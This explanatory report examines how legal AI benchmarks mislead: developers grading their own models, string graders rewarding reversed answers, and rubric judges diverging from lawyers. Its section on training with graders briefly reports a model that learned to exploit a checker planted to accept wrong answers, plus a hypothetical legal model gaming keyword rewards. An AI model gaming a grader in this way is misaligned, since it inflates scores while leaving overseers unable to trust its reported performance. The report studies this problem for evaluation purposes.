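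This explains much of the disagreement between the other two experiments. In *SemVerBench*, independent programs supplied the answer key, which removed the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. Translation has no single right answer, so Xu and colleagues had the model grade the answers instead of using a key. The prompts also differed, as *SemVerBench* asked its models for difficult questions, while Xu and colleagues asked for passages with a reference translation and found that this steered the models towards passages they could translate well.

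People usually write a company's benchmark, and they may make different mistakes from the company's model. But if the lawyers who wrote a model's training examples misread a rule and also write the answer key, the model can gain marks for repeating their error in the same way. Having outside lawyers write the key should remove more bias than having them reword the questions. The experiments can't show how large the bias is at a real company, because none of the models had a product to sell or could choose which rivals to include.

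### Cases where the author's model lost

OpenAI has published a benchmark on which a competitor's model came first. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing who had produced it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The graders judged 47.6% of its work to be as good as the human expert's or better.

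OpenAI might have avoided this result by scoring accuracy alone, which would have been easy to defend. That would probably have helped GPT-5, which was particularly strong on accuracy, while Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. OpenAI instead asked the graders which piece of work they preferred overall.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have handicapped its competitor through the test settings either. It ran Claude in Anthropic's app so that Claude could use a new file-creation feature, and gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its win rate by about five points, but Patwardhan and colleagues reported this as a separate experiment. They also admit that graders may have recognised some models, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself.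 Graders recruited by OpenAI would have had more reason to favour OpenAI's models than Claude, so this weakness doesn't undermine Claude's win.

OpenAI also abandoned a benchmark it had helped create. In 2024, software developers screened problems from SWE-bench, an academic test, for OpenAI, which published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 27.6% of those problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

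The admission is useful, but OpenAI made it only after quoting its own scores on the test for well over a year. The test was also saturated by then, so OpenAI gave up little by dropping it. The case is better evidence that authors can miss serious faults than that they will correct them promptly. Professional developers had screened the test for such faults and missed them.

*GDPval* shows that a developer's benchmark can rank a rival's model first, but nobody knows how often this happens. A developer can withhold a benchmark if its own model loses, so published losses may be a small share of the total. However, a developer may gain credibility by publishing a loss, especially if its next model can then show progress.

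### Sponsored drug trials

Medical researchers have studied a similar conflict of interest for decades. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At a ratio of 1.27, if 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

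The sponsored studies did not look worse on the standard checks for bias, and they reported adequate blinding more often. These checks cover whether researchers carried out a study properly, but mostly not whether the sponsor chose a weak competitor or gave it at an unsuitable dose.

Trials that compare two companies' drugs are the closest parallel to a benchmark that ranks rival models. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Drug companies sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and 90% of the sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's drug overall. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them. Heres and colleagues found possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording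 of the results. A developer makes similar choices when it sets up a rival's model, selects the test items, weights the scores and writes the announcement.

The size of the effect in drug trials is not a reliable estimate of its size in benchmarks. Part of the difference in medicine may exist because companies pay for trials they already expect to succeed. A drug also stays the same during a trial, whereas a developer can keep training its model until it does well on the test, which could make the bias larger. But outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on new models within days, which they can't do with a trial on hundreds of patients, and this may discourage developers from publishing an obviously slanted test. The drug trials do show that honest, well-run studies can still tend to favour whoever paid for them.

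### What a direct study would need

The antipsychotic trials suggest running the same models on benchmarks written by competing developers. Suppose company A's model leads company B's by 6 points on A's benchmark and trails it by 2 points on B's. If each company gains the same advantage from writing the benchmark, A's true lead plus that advantage is 6, and A's true lead minus it is –2. The true lead is therefore 2 points and the advantage is 4. If the two advantages may differ, the study also needs a benchmark that neither company wrote.

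Comparing two companies' benchmarks can show whether each favours its own company's model only if both measure the same ability. If company A tests contract drafting and company B tests case-law research, each company's model may win on its own benchmark because it really is better at that work. To address this, outside lawyers could write new items, answers and rubrics from A's written description of the ability it wants to test, without seeing the ones A wrote. If the lead of A's model shrinks on the new items, the likely cause is how A wrote its test rather than its choice of subject.

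To test whether developers' benchmarks favour their own models, an outside group would have to run all the models in comparable harnesses, so that the effects of uneven settings aren't mistaken for favouritism. It should use models finished before the benchmarks came out, because later ones may have trained on the questions. It should also record which models each developer used to filter the questions, since filtering can hide an advantage for the developer's own models.

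If the estimated advantage varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points, such a study would need about 49 benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 2 points. The 36 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted would be enough to detect an average advantage of about 2.3 points, but only if they were independent. They may not be, since 10 of them come from OpenAI.

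Even a study of all 36 would miss the tests that companies wrote but never published. Researchers could include those only if they had access to the companies' internal records, or if developers registered each benchmark before running any model on it and then reported the result whichever model won.

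## How do exact-match, regex and keyword-overlap graders give credit to wrong answers?

A string grader checks an answer's wording rather than its meaning, so an answer that resembles the key scores well even if it is wrong. This method works for single-label answers but often fails for sentences of legal reasoning.

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a court would enforce a non-compete covenant in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for five years after leaving. The reference answer is "the covenant is not enforceable because the restraint is too long". One model gives the opposite answer, "the covenant is enforceable because the restraint is not too long". Another correctly answers "a court would refuse to uphold this clause since five years exceeds what is reasonable". Several common graders score the opposite answer far higher than the correct paraphrase.

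### How each grader works

*Normalised exact match* converts both texts to lower case, deletes punctuation and extra spaces, and gives a score of 1 if the results are identical and 0 if they aren't. Some versions also delete "a", "an" and "the", but all the counts below keep them. The reversed answer rightly gets 0, but so does the paraphrase, because only a copy of the reference can pass.

*Regex extraction* isolates the answer from the rest of the output before comparing it with the key. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a line such as "Final answer: not enforceable", and the program extracts and normalises the text after "Final answer:". If the program doesn't find that phrase, it either marks the answer wrong or tries a looser pattern, such as the last label anywhere in the output.

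A *keyword grader* holds a list of words and checks which of them occur anywhere in the answer:

keyword score = listed words found ÷ listed words

With the list "not", "enforceable", "restraint" and "long", the reversed answer gets four out of four and the paraphrase gets none.

*Token F1* splits both texts into words, or tokens, and counts the words they share, regardless of order. A word that occurs twice in both texts counts twice.

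precision (P) = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall (R) = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The reversed answer uses the same 11 words as the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.0. Only the position of "not" has changed, and token F1 ignores position. The paraphrase has 15 words and shares only "is" with the reference, so its precision is 1/15, its recall is 1/11 and its F1 is 2/26, or about 0.08.

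*ROUGE-L*, a measure that researchers designed for summaries, does take order into account. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words:

P = L ÷ words in the answer

R = L ÷ words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Deleting "not" from the reference and from the reversed answer leaves the same ten words in the same order, so L is 10 and the score is 10/11, or 0.91. Reversing the legal outcome costs one word in eleven. (Two related measures, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, count shared single words and shared pairs of neighbouring words.)

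The table applies these graders to six answers. Regex extraction is missing because it needs a labelled final line.

| Answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Keywords | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with a capital letter and a full stop | Yes | 1 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the covenant is enforceable because the restraint is not too long" | No | 0 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
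| "a court would refuse to uphold this clause since five years exceeds what is reasonable" | Yes | 0 | 0/4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| "not enforceable restraint long" | Only a word list | 0 | 4/4 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| "is the covenant enforceable or is the restraint too long" | Only a question | 0 | 3/4 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| "the covenant is not enforceable because the employee is too old" | Right result, wrong reason | 0 | 2/4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

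### Credit for wrong answers

Keyword-overlap graders can give credit to an answer that reverses the correct conclusion, because they give "not", "unless" and "except" no more weight than "the", even though these words can decide a legal question. An author could store "not enforceable" as a single phrase, so that an answer of "enforceable" would lose a keyword. But a correct answer that says the covenant "is not, on these facts, enforceable" would lose it too. A loose regex can also give credit to reversed answers. If the key is "enforceable" and the program accepts any final line that contains those letters, "not enforceable" and "unenforceable" both pass.

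A list of four keywords with no grammar gets full marks from the keyword grader, and its token F1 is almost seven times that of the correct paraphrase. Regexes gave similar credit in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test on suspected money laundering that used them to look for signs of reasoning in models' written analyses. The correct answer was available for 760 analyses, and 421 of these passed the regex checks with the wrong answer. Closing a loophole that had let some analyses pass without the required signs of reasoning only reduced the number to 417, so most of the 760 used the vocabulary of an investigation but reached the wrong conclusion.

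Copied text scores well for the same reason. In the fifth row of the table, the model only repeats a question about the covenant and gets a token F1 of 0.86. This can happen more easily on a long legal task, because the prompt may include a statute and several pages of facts that the reference answer also quotes.

An answer can have the right label but bad reasoning, as with the question about the sale of a bike. A regex that extracts only "not enforceable" gives full marks to the last answer in the table. Guessing between two labels also gets about half of them right.

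A model can also get credit for citing the right case in support of a different point. *CLERC* (2024) tests whether models can write the next paragraph of a US court opinion, and one of its measures is the share of expected citations that the model includes. In one opinion, the judge cited *Kayes v. Pacific Lumber* for the point that corporate officers can be personally liable. Llama-3-8B cited the same page of the case, but for a definition of "fiduciary" that the opinion had already given. The measure gave the model credit for the citation, although its paragraph did not make the judge's point about liability.

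### Marks lost by right answers

String graders also reject correct answers, and this seems to be the more common error for short final answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that mark answers during training. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that had the same value as the key but were written differently, such as "0.5" for "1/2".

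In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts comparisons. They gave 36 open-weight models questions from 15 tests and told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. After extracting the answer with a regex, they graded it using exact match for multiple-choice questions, ROUGE-L for questions about a passage and a specialised checker for mathematics. They treated a larger language model's labels as the correct verdicts, since these matched the labels of 11 human annotators 97.5% of the time.

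The string grader reached the right verdict on 88.8% of multiple-choice answers, 87.3% of mathematics answers and 73.0% of answers about a passage. Models lost marks at different stages:

- Llama-3 70B scored 30.4 points too low in mathematics, and 29.0 of those points came from outputs in which the regex found no answer.
- Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points too low on multiple choice. The regex nearly always found its answer, but the comparison with the key then failed. The model fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36.
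- Gemma-3 27B followed the format perfectly on questions about a passage and still lost 28.7 points. The team attributes many such losses to wordy answers, because every extra word lowers the ROUGE-L precision.

A model can also rank too high because the grader marks other models too low. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places this way, although its own multiple-choice score was almost exactly right. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, found that regex grading put Gemma-3-27B ahead of Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, while human graders and a model judge both put Qwen ahead. The report attributes the reversal to formatting, such as bold text or a box around the answer, which a regex may not recognise.

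Better answer extraction doesn't always change model rankings. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved the extraction of answers to Korean questions, and the new rankings were nearly the same as the old ones, with a correlation of 0.99. Many of the remaining failures were real ones, in which the model gave no answer or just repeated the options. Format errors change a ranking when they affect some models much more than others, and a benchmark author has to read the rejected answers to know whether they do.

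### "The mark is fanciful"

Harvey made its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* explains that the standard exact-match grader for *LegalBench* can mark correct answers wrong. For example, one answer key is "fanciful", the legal term for a trademark that is an invented word, and the grader marks both "the mark is fanciful" and "answer: fanciful" wrong.

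The tasks date from a time when many models only continued the text in the prompt. The prompt showed a few solved examples and stopped where the next label should go, so the natural continuation was one word. Current chat models tend to reply in a sentence, so Harvey used structured outputs, which restrict replies to a fixed format, for its own model on the exact-match tasks. Harvey says this added no legal content to the prompt.

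The change is reasonable, since "the mark is fanciful" is a correct answer and a legal benchmark shouldn't test whether a model leaves out three words. But the comparison with other models may be unfair. Harvey took their scores from Vals, a testing company that runs a public *LegalBench* leaderboard, and doesn't say how Vals handled such replies. Unless Vals also cleaned them up, some of the difference between the scores comes from the output setting. Suppose two models both know the right label 85% of the time, but one of them puts 4% of its correct labels in a sentence. If the grader marks those answers wrong, that model scores 81.6% and appears to be 3.4 points worse at law.

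Harvey avoided this on two other legal tests by running every model itself and scoring them all the same way. Its disclosure of the formatting difference on *LegalBench* also matters, because readers would have no reason to suspect one from the final percentages alone.

### Word overlap and expert opinion

Two lawyers can reach the same conclusion with different arguments, so overlap with a single reference text is likely to be a poor measure of legal writing. The evidence mostly supports this, but the studies are small.

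In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), seven programs each summarised the same five Indian court judgments, and three law experts rated the 35 summaries from 0 to 5. The experts' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores and 0.13 with ROUGE-L scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation was lower still, at 0.07, for BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms can count as similar.

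These correlations are imprecise because the team calculated one for each program from only five summaries, then averaged the seven results. The experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.525 on average, which limits how well any automatic score could match them. The method also tests whether ROUGE can pick out a program's better summaries, not whether it ranks the programs correctly.

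The paper's other results suggest that ROUGE can also rank programs wrongly. The experts gave their highest average rating, 3.9, to DSDR, which builds a summary by copying whole sentences from the judgment. They gave 2.8 to BART-MCS, which writes its own sentences. But on the full test set of 100 judgments, BART-MCS had a higher ROUGE-L score than DSDR, 0.330 to 0.270.

*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) offers some evidence that ROUGE scores track human ratings. It found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between human ratings of legal summaries and both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but none was statistically significant. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites a Swiss study of headnotes (the short summaries published with court decisions) in which ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.26 with expert ratings, and a model judge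 did no better. It also cites German court press releases that experts ranked very differently even though their ROUGE scores were almost the same.

A model can also get high ROUGE scores while producing unsupported legal citations. *CLERC* had four models write the next paragraph of a court opinion, given the text before it and the cases it should cite. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE scores, but it also most often cited cases found neither in the supplied material nor earlier in the opinion. Its rate of these unsupported citations was 6.4%, compared with 4.3% to 5.3% for the other three models.

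GPT-4o included 89.9% of the citations it should have, compared with 62.6% for the next best model, and Gemma had the highest rate of unsupported citations when the researchers withheld the cited cases. The finding therefore doesn't make GPT-4o the worst of the four, but it does expose a gap in the metric. ROUGE counts a made-up case as only a few words that don't match, even though a lawyer who files it in court may face sanctions.

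### Where string graders work

String matching is sound when the author can list every acceptable answer in advance. Most *LegalBench* tasks meet this condition because their answers are short labels. People grade one open-ended task by hand, which asks models to state legal rules. MAUD, a test on merger agreements, asks 92 questions with fixed options. In Harvey's version, the model reads an excerpt and picks an option, so the program only has to check the choice.

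Copying is also fine when copying is the task. CUAD asks a program to find particular kinds of clause in 510 commercial contracts. Harvey accepts a passage if its Jaccard similarity to the passage that experts marked is at least 0.5:

Jaccard similarity = words in both passages ÷ words in either passage

A model can't score by paraphrasing or guessing here, because it has to find the right part of the contract, but the similarity threshold is low. If the experts marked a clause containing 40 different words and the model returns only 30 of them, the similarity is 0.75 and the passage counts as found, even if the missing ten words are "except where the buyer has given written notice of termination".

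A computer can work out the answers to some legal questions. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built 9,765 problems about which property a bankrupt person can keep. For example, if the debtor owns a car worth $6,000 and the only relevant rule protects up to $4,450 of a motor vehicle's value, creditors can take the remaining $1,550. The problem is much harder when eight assets fall under several shared limits, but it still has a best solution.

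Legal experts translated the federal rules and those of five states into a form software can process, and labelled more than 500 assets with the exemptions that apply to each. A solver then finds a legally valid way of using the exemptions that leaves the least property exposed. Nobody has to write an answer key by hand, so a developer can generate new problems whenever old ones may have leaked into training data.

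The grader reads the text after "FINAL ANSWER:" as structured data and ignores small differences in how the model writes citations and asset names. If the task is to produce the best plan, the grader accepts any legally valid plan that protects as much property as the solver's, so a correct plan isn't marked wrong for differing from the solver's. Output that the grader can't read counts as wrong, but this happened in only 0.01% to 2.54% of responses, depending on the model, so formatting had little influence on the results.

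Even a computed answer needs a careful comparison rule. Servantez and colleagues accept dollar amounts within about 5% of the correct figure, so $1,600 would pass when the correct answer is $1,550. Their printed formula divides the model's figure by the correct figure plus one. Taken literally, it rejects $0 and accepts $1 when the correct amount is $0, though the released software may handle this case differently. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

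The larger problem with string grading is that the author has to leave out questions that depend on subjective standards. Servantez and colleagues excluded rules with such standards, including exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary". The covenant question would also be excluded, because it depends on whether five years is a reasonable restraint. Lawyers spend much of their time on questions like that. Nagl cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice results by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays, so a score on closed questions may be a poor measure of legal writing.

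### When one company controls the grader and the output format

Both kinds of error affect a model's measured score. If a model is right on a share *a* of the items, and the grader rejects a share *m* of its right answers and accepts a share *c* of its wrong ones, then:

measured score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a benchmark author's model and a rival's model both answer 80% of the legal questions correctly. The grader rejects 5% of the rival's correct answers because of their format, so the rival's model scores 76%. The author's model always uses the expected format, so it loses no credit this way. If the grader also accepts 10% of its wrong answers because they contain the expected keywords, it scores 82%, six points more than an equally accurate model.

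A company can favor its own model by accident if its engineers choose "Final answer:" as the benchmark's answer marker because they already use it in their training examples. Their model would have seen the marker thousands of times, while a rival model first encounters it in the prompt. Llama-3 70B lost 29 points in mathematics to unreadable outputs, which suggests how much familiarity with a format can matter, although it was an extreme case among the models tested. An outside author's format may also suit one model better than another, but that author has no stake in which model benefits and cannot train either model to fit it.

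The advantage can grow if the company also uses the grader to give rewards during training. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. Random errors, which a model can't learn to cause, mostly just slow its training, but a model can learn to produce a feature that reliably earns a reward. In one arithmetic experiment, researchers deliberately made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model's true accuracy was 0.6% after training with that checker, compared with 85.6% after training with one that had no planted flaw. The model did not learn to exploit a planted flaw that worked only half the time.

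Any developer would notice a collapse to 0.6%, but a legal model that had learned to mention "restraint" and "reasonable" in every answer about covenants would be much harder to spot, because good answers often contain those words. If the company then reported results from the same grader, the score would rise with each round of training whether or not the legal analysis improved.

For questions with a closed answer, much of the formatting advantage is easy to remove. The benchmark's author can require every model to use the same output structure, or add a step in which each model restates its final answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) tested a restatement step and found that scores depended much less on the choice of extraction rule. Reducing an explanation of why a covenant is unenforceable to a label would lose the reasoning. According to Nagl, the leading legal benchmarks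 have turned to model judges since 2025, with rubrics that experts write, or at least start, for each task.

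## What does a rubric grader measure in a legal answer?

A rubric grader mostly measures whether an answer contains what the rubric's author expected. When an expert writes the rubric for the particular task, the scores often follow lawyers' marks fairly closely. But an answer can still score well despite an error that ruins it, and a good argument that the rubric's author didn't foresee can earn little credit.

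### What makes a legal answer good

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as graders of student exam answers, including some from a German mock exam. In the mock exam, a city bans feeding pigeons and orders a resident who keeps feeding them to stop. He asks a court to annul the order, partly because the council adopted the ban without putting it on its meeting agenda.

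A good answer finds the issue, which is that the order depends on the ban, so the court has to examine both. It then states the rule on how a council must adopt such a ban, explains what the rule requires, applies it to the missing agenda item and reaches a result. German law students learn to write in this sequence, and Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of German legal cases around it in *BenGER*. They warn that fluent writing can hide a missing application step, as when an answer states the agenda rule correctly and declares the ban void without explaining why the missing item breaks the rule.

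The answer also needs authority that exists, is still good law and supports the point. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave 13 models 413 questions about US law. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every rubric criterion but failed a check of its sources, because a cited web address was invalid or didn't lead to the authority claimed. (They work at Vals AI, which also runs the *LegalBench* leaderboard.)

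Two good answers can reach different results. Nagl explains that German examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong, though they can give it fewer marks if the argument is weak. They also must not penalise the same mistake twice. If a student wrongly decides an early question, the examiner has to judge the steps that follow from it as if that decision were correct. A rubric based on a single model answer can easily break both rules.

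### How much lawyers disagree

In a 1968 study, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, the reliability of a single professor's grade was .58, where 1 would mean that all differences in grades came from the essays rather than the graders. Reliability was similar among three blind reviewers of the *BenGER* case solutions, at .63 per reviewer.

Nagl and colleagues also cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 German beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. About 15 people marked each answer, and their highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average. If the grades roughly follow a normal distribution, two graders picked at random would differ by only about two points, but that is still enough to turn many passes into fails.

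Averaging several graders helps a great deal. If each grader has reliability r and their errors are independent, the average of k graders has:

reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For 17 professors at .58, this gives .96, the figure the 1968 study found for the average of all 17. For three reviewers at .63, it gives .84. A single lawyer is therefore a much noisier standard for testing a model judge than a panel is.

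Rubrics also help human graders agree more closely. In a German study that Nagl cites, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. But graders using the same scheme still interpret its criteria differently, and some are stricter than others.

### How a rubric becomes a score

Practising attorneys spent about four hours on each question in *Legal Research Bench*, writing the question, a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric. Another attorney then reviewed the result. The average rubric has 9.4 criteria, each worth one to three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion. Each criterion is meant to be necessary for a correct answer, and all of them together are meant to be sufficient.

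The rubric for Harvey's BigLaw Bench awards points but also subtracts them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. Al Zubaer and colleagues used a rubric that divides 100 points among parts of the expected solution, then used a table to convert the total to the German 18-point scale.

To apply a rubric, a program sends the model judge the task, the answer and the criteria, often with the source documents. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion, usually yes or no, and ideally a program adds up the points, since models make mistakes in addition. The criterion pass rate (criteria met ÷ all criteria) and the all-pass rate (answers that meet every criterion ÷ all answers) both ignore how many points each criterion is worth. A third score takes this into account:

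weighted score = points for criteria met ÷ points available

Claude Opus 4.8 came first on *Legal Research Bench* with an all-pass rate of 42.9%, but its weighted score was 85.4%. The all-pass rate is closer to what a lawyer needs if every criterion is essential, because one missed exception can change the advice.

The all-pass rate also depends on how many criteria the rubric writer divides the task into. Across the 13 models, it was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with 13 or more. Questions with longer rubrics may be harder, but splitting one criterion into three can lower the rate even if the task stays the same. A single marking error can also fail a whole answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, it will fail 37% of flawless answers to questions with nine criteria.

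Tasks with long rubrics can skew the criterion pass rate if a company pools the criteria from all its tasks. The 30 BigLaw Bench tasks that Harvey has released for research have between 2 and 26 criteria each, so the task with the most criteria would count 13 times as much as the one with the fewest.

### How a wrong answer can beat a right one

The covenant in the earlier example stops an employee from working for a competitor for five years. Suppose her employer stopped paying her two months before she left, and the governing law treats this breach as serious enough to release her from the covenant. The rubric's author overlooks this and considers only whether the restraint is reasonable.

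Answer A discusses everything the author had in mind. It states the test for employees but applies the more lenient test that courts use for people who sell a business, and wrongly concludes that the covenant binds the employee. Answer B correctly explains that the unpaid wages release her, so the length of the restraint doesn't matter.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
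| Identifies enforceability as the issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| States that a restraint on an employee must be reasonable | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Discusses the five-year period | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Discusses the geographical area | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discusses the employer's legitimate interests | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concludes that a court would not enforce the covenant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **3** |

Answer A is wrong but scores five points higher than answer B, even though the judge has applied every criterion correctly. A passes 83% of the criteria and B passes 33%. All-pass grading would reject A, but it would also reject B.

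A's score is easy to correct. If the criteria on the period, the area and the employer's interests required the answer to apply the employee test to each, A would score only 3. Giving B proper credit is harder. The rubric's author could add separate criteria for the unpaid wages, but B's route has fewer steps. If the total stayed at ten points, B would lose points for skipping steps it didn't need. If only the applicable criteria counted, B would score 100% for a much shorter analysis. Nagl recommends that the examiner decide in advance how many points each route is worth, and that a person read any answer that takes an unforeseen route.

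This problem can be worse when the model's developer writes the rubric. Lawyers who have read hundreds of answers from their own model know which lines of reasoning are common in them, so they are more likely to include those in the rubric than one that appears only in a rival model's answers.

A good rubric can also expose an answer that merely sounds right. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark that Alibaba's Qwen team helped to write, gives an example. A couple divorced but went on living together, and the question was how to divide their lottery winnings. One answer scored 76.5 out of 80 when judged without a rubric and 49 with one. It got full marks for its conclusion but lost points for its analysis and for leaving out the statute on dividing jointly owned property. However, the example doesn't include a lawyer's mark, so the lower score isn't necessarily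 the better one. The answer also lost two points for not mentioning why the couple had divorced.

When a model writes the rubric, lawyers save time, but this doesn't solve the problem of answers that take unforeseen routes. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model propose criteria for four company due-diligence tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. One human-written criterion requires that the "Executive Summary includes total contract value of $43.2 million". The model's full list of proposals covered 87.6% of the human-written criteria, but the 60 highest-ranked proposals covered only 34.9%.

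The ranking favoured ideas that came up repeatedly among the proposals, so a rare but decisive point such as the unpaid wages could easily drop out. The study's main weaknesses are the small number of tasks and the use of the same model to propose the criteria and decide whether they matched the human ones.

### How closely model judges match lawyers

Al Zubaer and colleagues compared 27 models with human graders on 87 student answers, 71 in criminal law and 16 in public law. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

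kappa = 1 − (average squared difference in marks ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

When the judge had a sample solution and a rubric, the best agreement with the instructor was .91 in public law and .60 in criminal law. Human assistants who used the rubric also reached .91 in public law. Nagl reports .58 and .31 for the judge when it had neither document.

The public-law result comes from only 16 answers to one case, so it is imprecise. The criminal-law answers were about four times as long, and the study gives no human agreement figure for them. A legal expert wrote the criminal-law rubric from the instructor's guidance, so its weights may differ from those the instructor intended. With the extra material, GPT-5's agreement rose but GPT-5.1's fell.

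Cope and colleagues found similar results with US law-school exams. GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four exams, and its marks correlated with the professors' marks at .78 to .93 when it used the professors' rubrics and at .66 to .80 when it didn't.

On *Legal Research Bench*, three attorneys and three candidate judges marked 341 criteria in 45 model answers. GPT-5.4, which became the benchmark's judge, agreed with the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%. The majority view of three people is a steadier standard than one colleague's view, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.4 marks better than a lawyer. If all three attorneys marked every criterion, the 83.4% implies that each agreed with the majority about 92% of the time on average. That figure is biased in the attorneys' favor, because each one's vote helps form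 the majority.

GPT-5.4's all-pass verdict on whole answers matched the majority 86.7% of the time, close to the human figure of 87.9%. Drozdov and colleagues chose questions with objective answers, so the result may not carry over to questions that good lawyers disagree about.

The *BenGER* judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used a reference solution and ten general criteria instead of a rubric for each task. Its marks correlated at .76 with the average of three blind reviewers. If graders' errors are independent, a fourth human reviewer would reach about .73, so on this measure the judge did about as well as another person. But Nagl, who also led that study, reports that the judge's marks differed most from people's on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution's. The average correlation can therefore be high even if the judge is unreliable on the answers that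 need a grader's discretion.

### The Polish appeals-board exam

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. All three models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice part but failed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment.

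Nagl reports that a model judge, given the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored the three judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 because of fundamental errors.

Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a newer judge might do better. But the gap is too large to be ordinary disagreement between graders, and there are two plausible reasons the other studies didn't find one like it. Student answers vary widely in how much they cover, so a judge that only measures coverage can still rank them quite well. Language models write fluent answers that cover nearly everything, so the important difference between them may be a single wrong step. Adding up rubric points also leaves no natural way to account for an error that makes the rest of the answer worthless. In the covenant example, answer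 A keeps its eight points no matter how badly its advice would hurt the client.

One remedy is to name the fatal errors in advance and let any of them override the point total. *Legal Research Bench* does this for sources by failing any answer that contains an invalid web address. But the grader still has to recognise the fatal error, and nobody has tested whether an explicit rule would have helped the Polish judge do so. A company that compares legal models only by point total could report scores near 90 for work that an official examiner would fail.

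### JudgmentBench

Instead of using a rubric, graders can compare two answers and choose the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 lawyers on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, such as drafting a client email about a merger or finding weaknesses in a court filing. Seven of the nine authors work at Stanford, one at Harvey and one at Snorkel AI. Harvey supplied the tasks and their rubrics, and Snorkel recruited 40 of the lawyers. The results reflect poorly on Harvey's rubrics, so Harvey's involvement is not an obvious reason to doubt the results.

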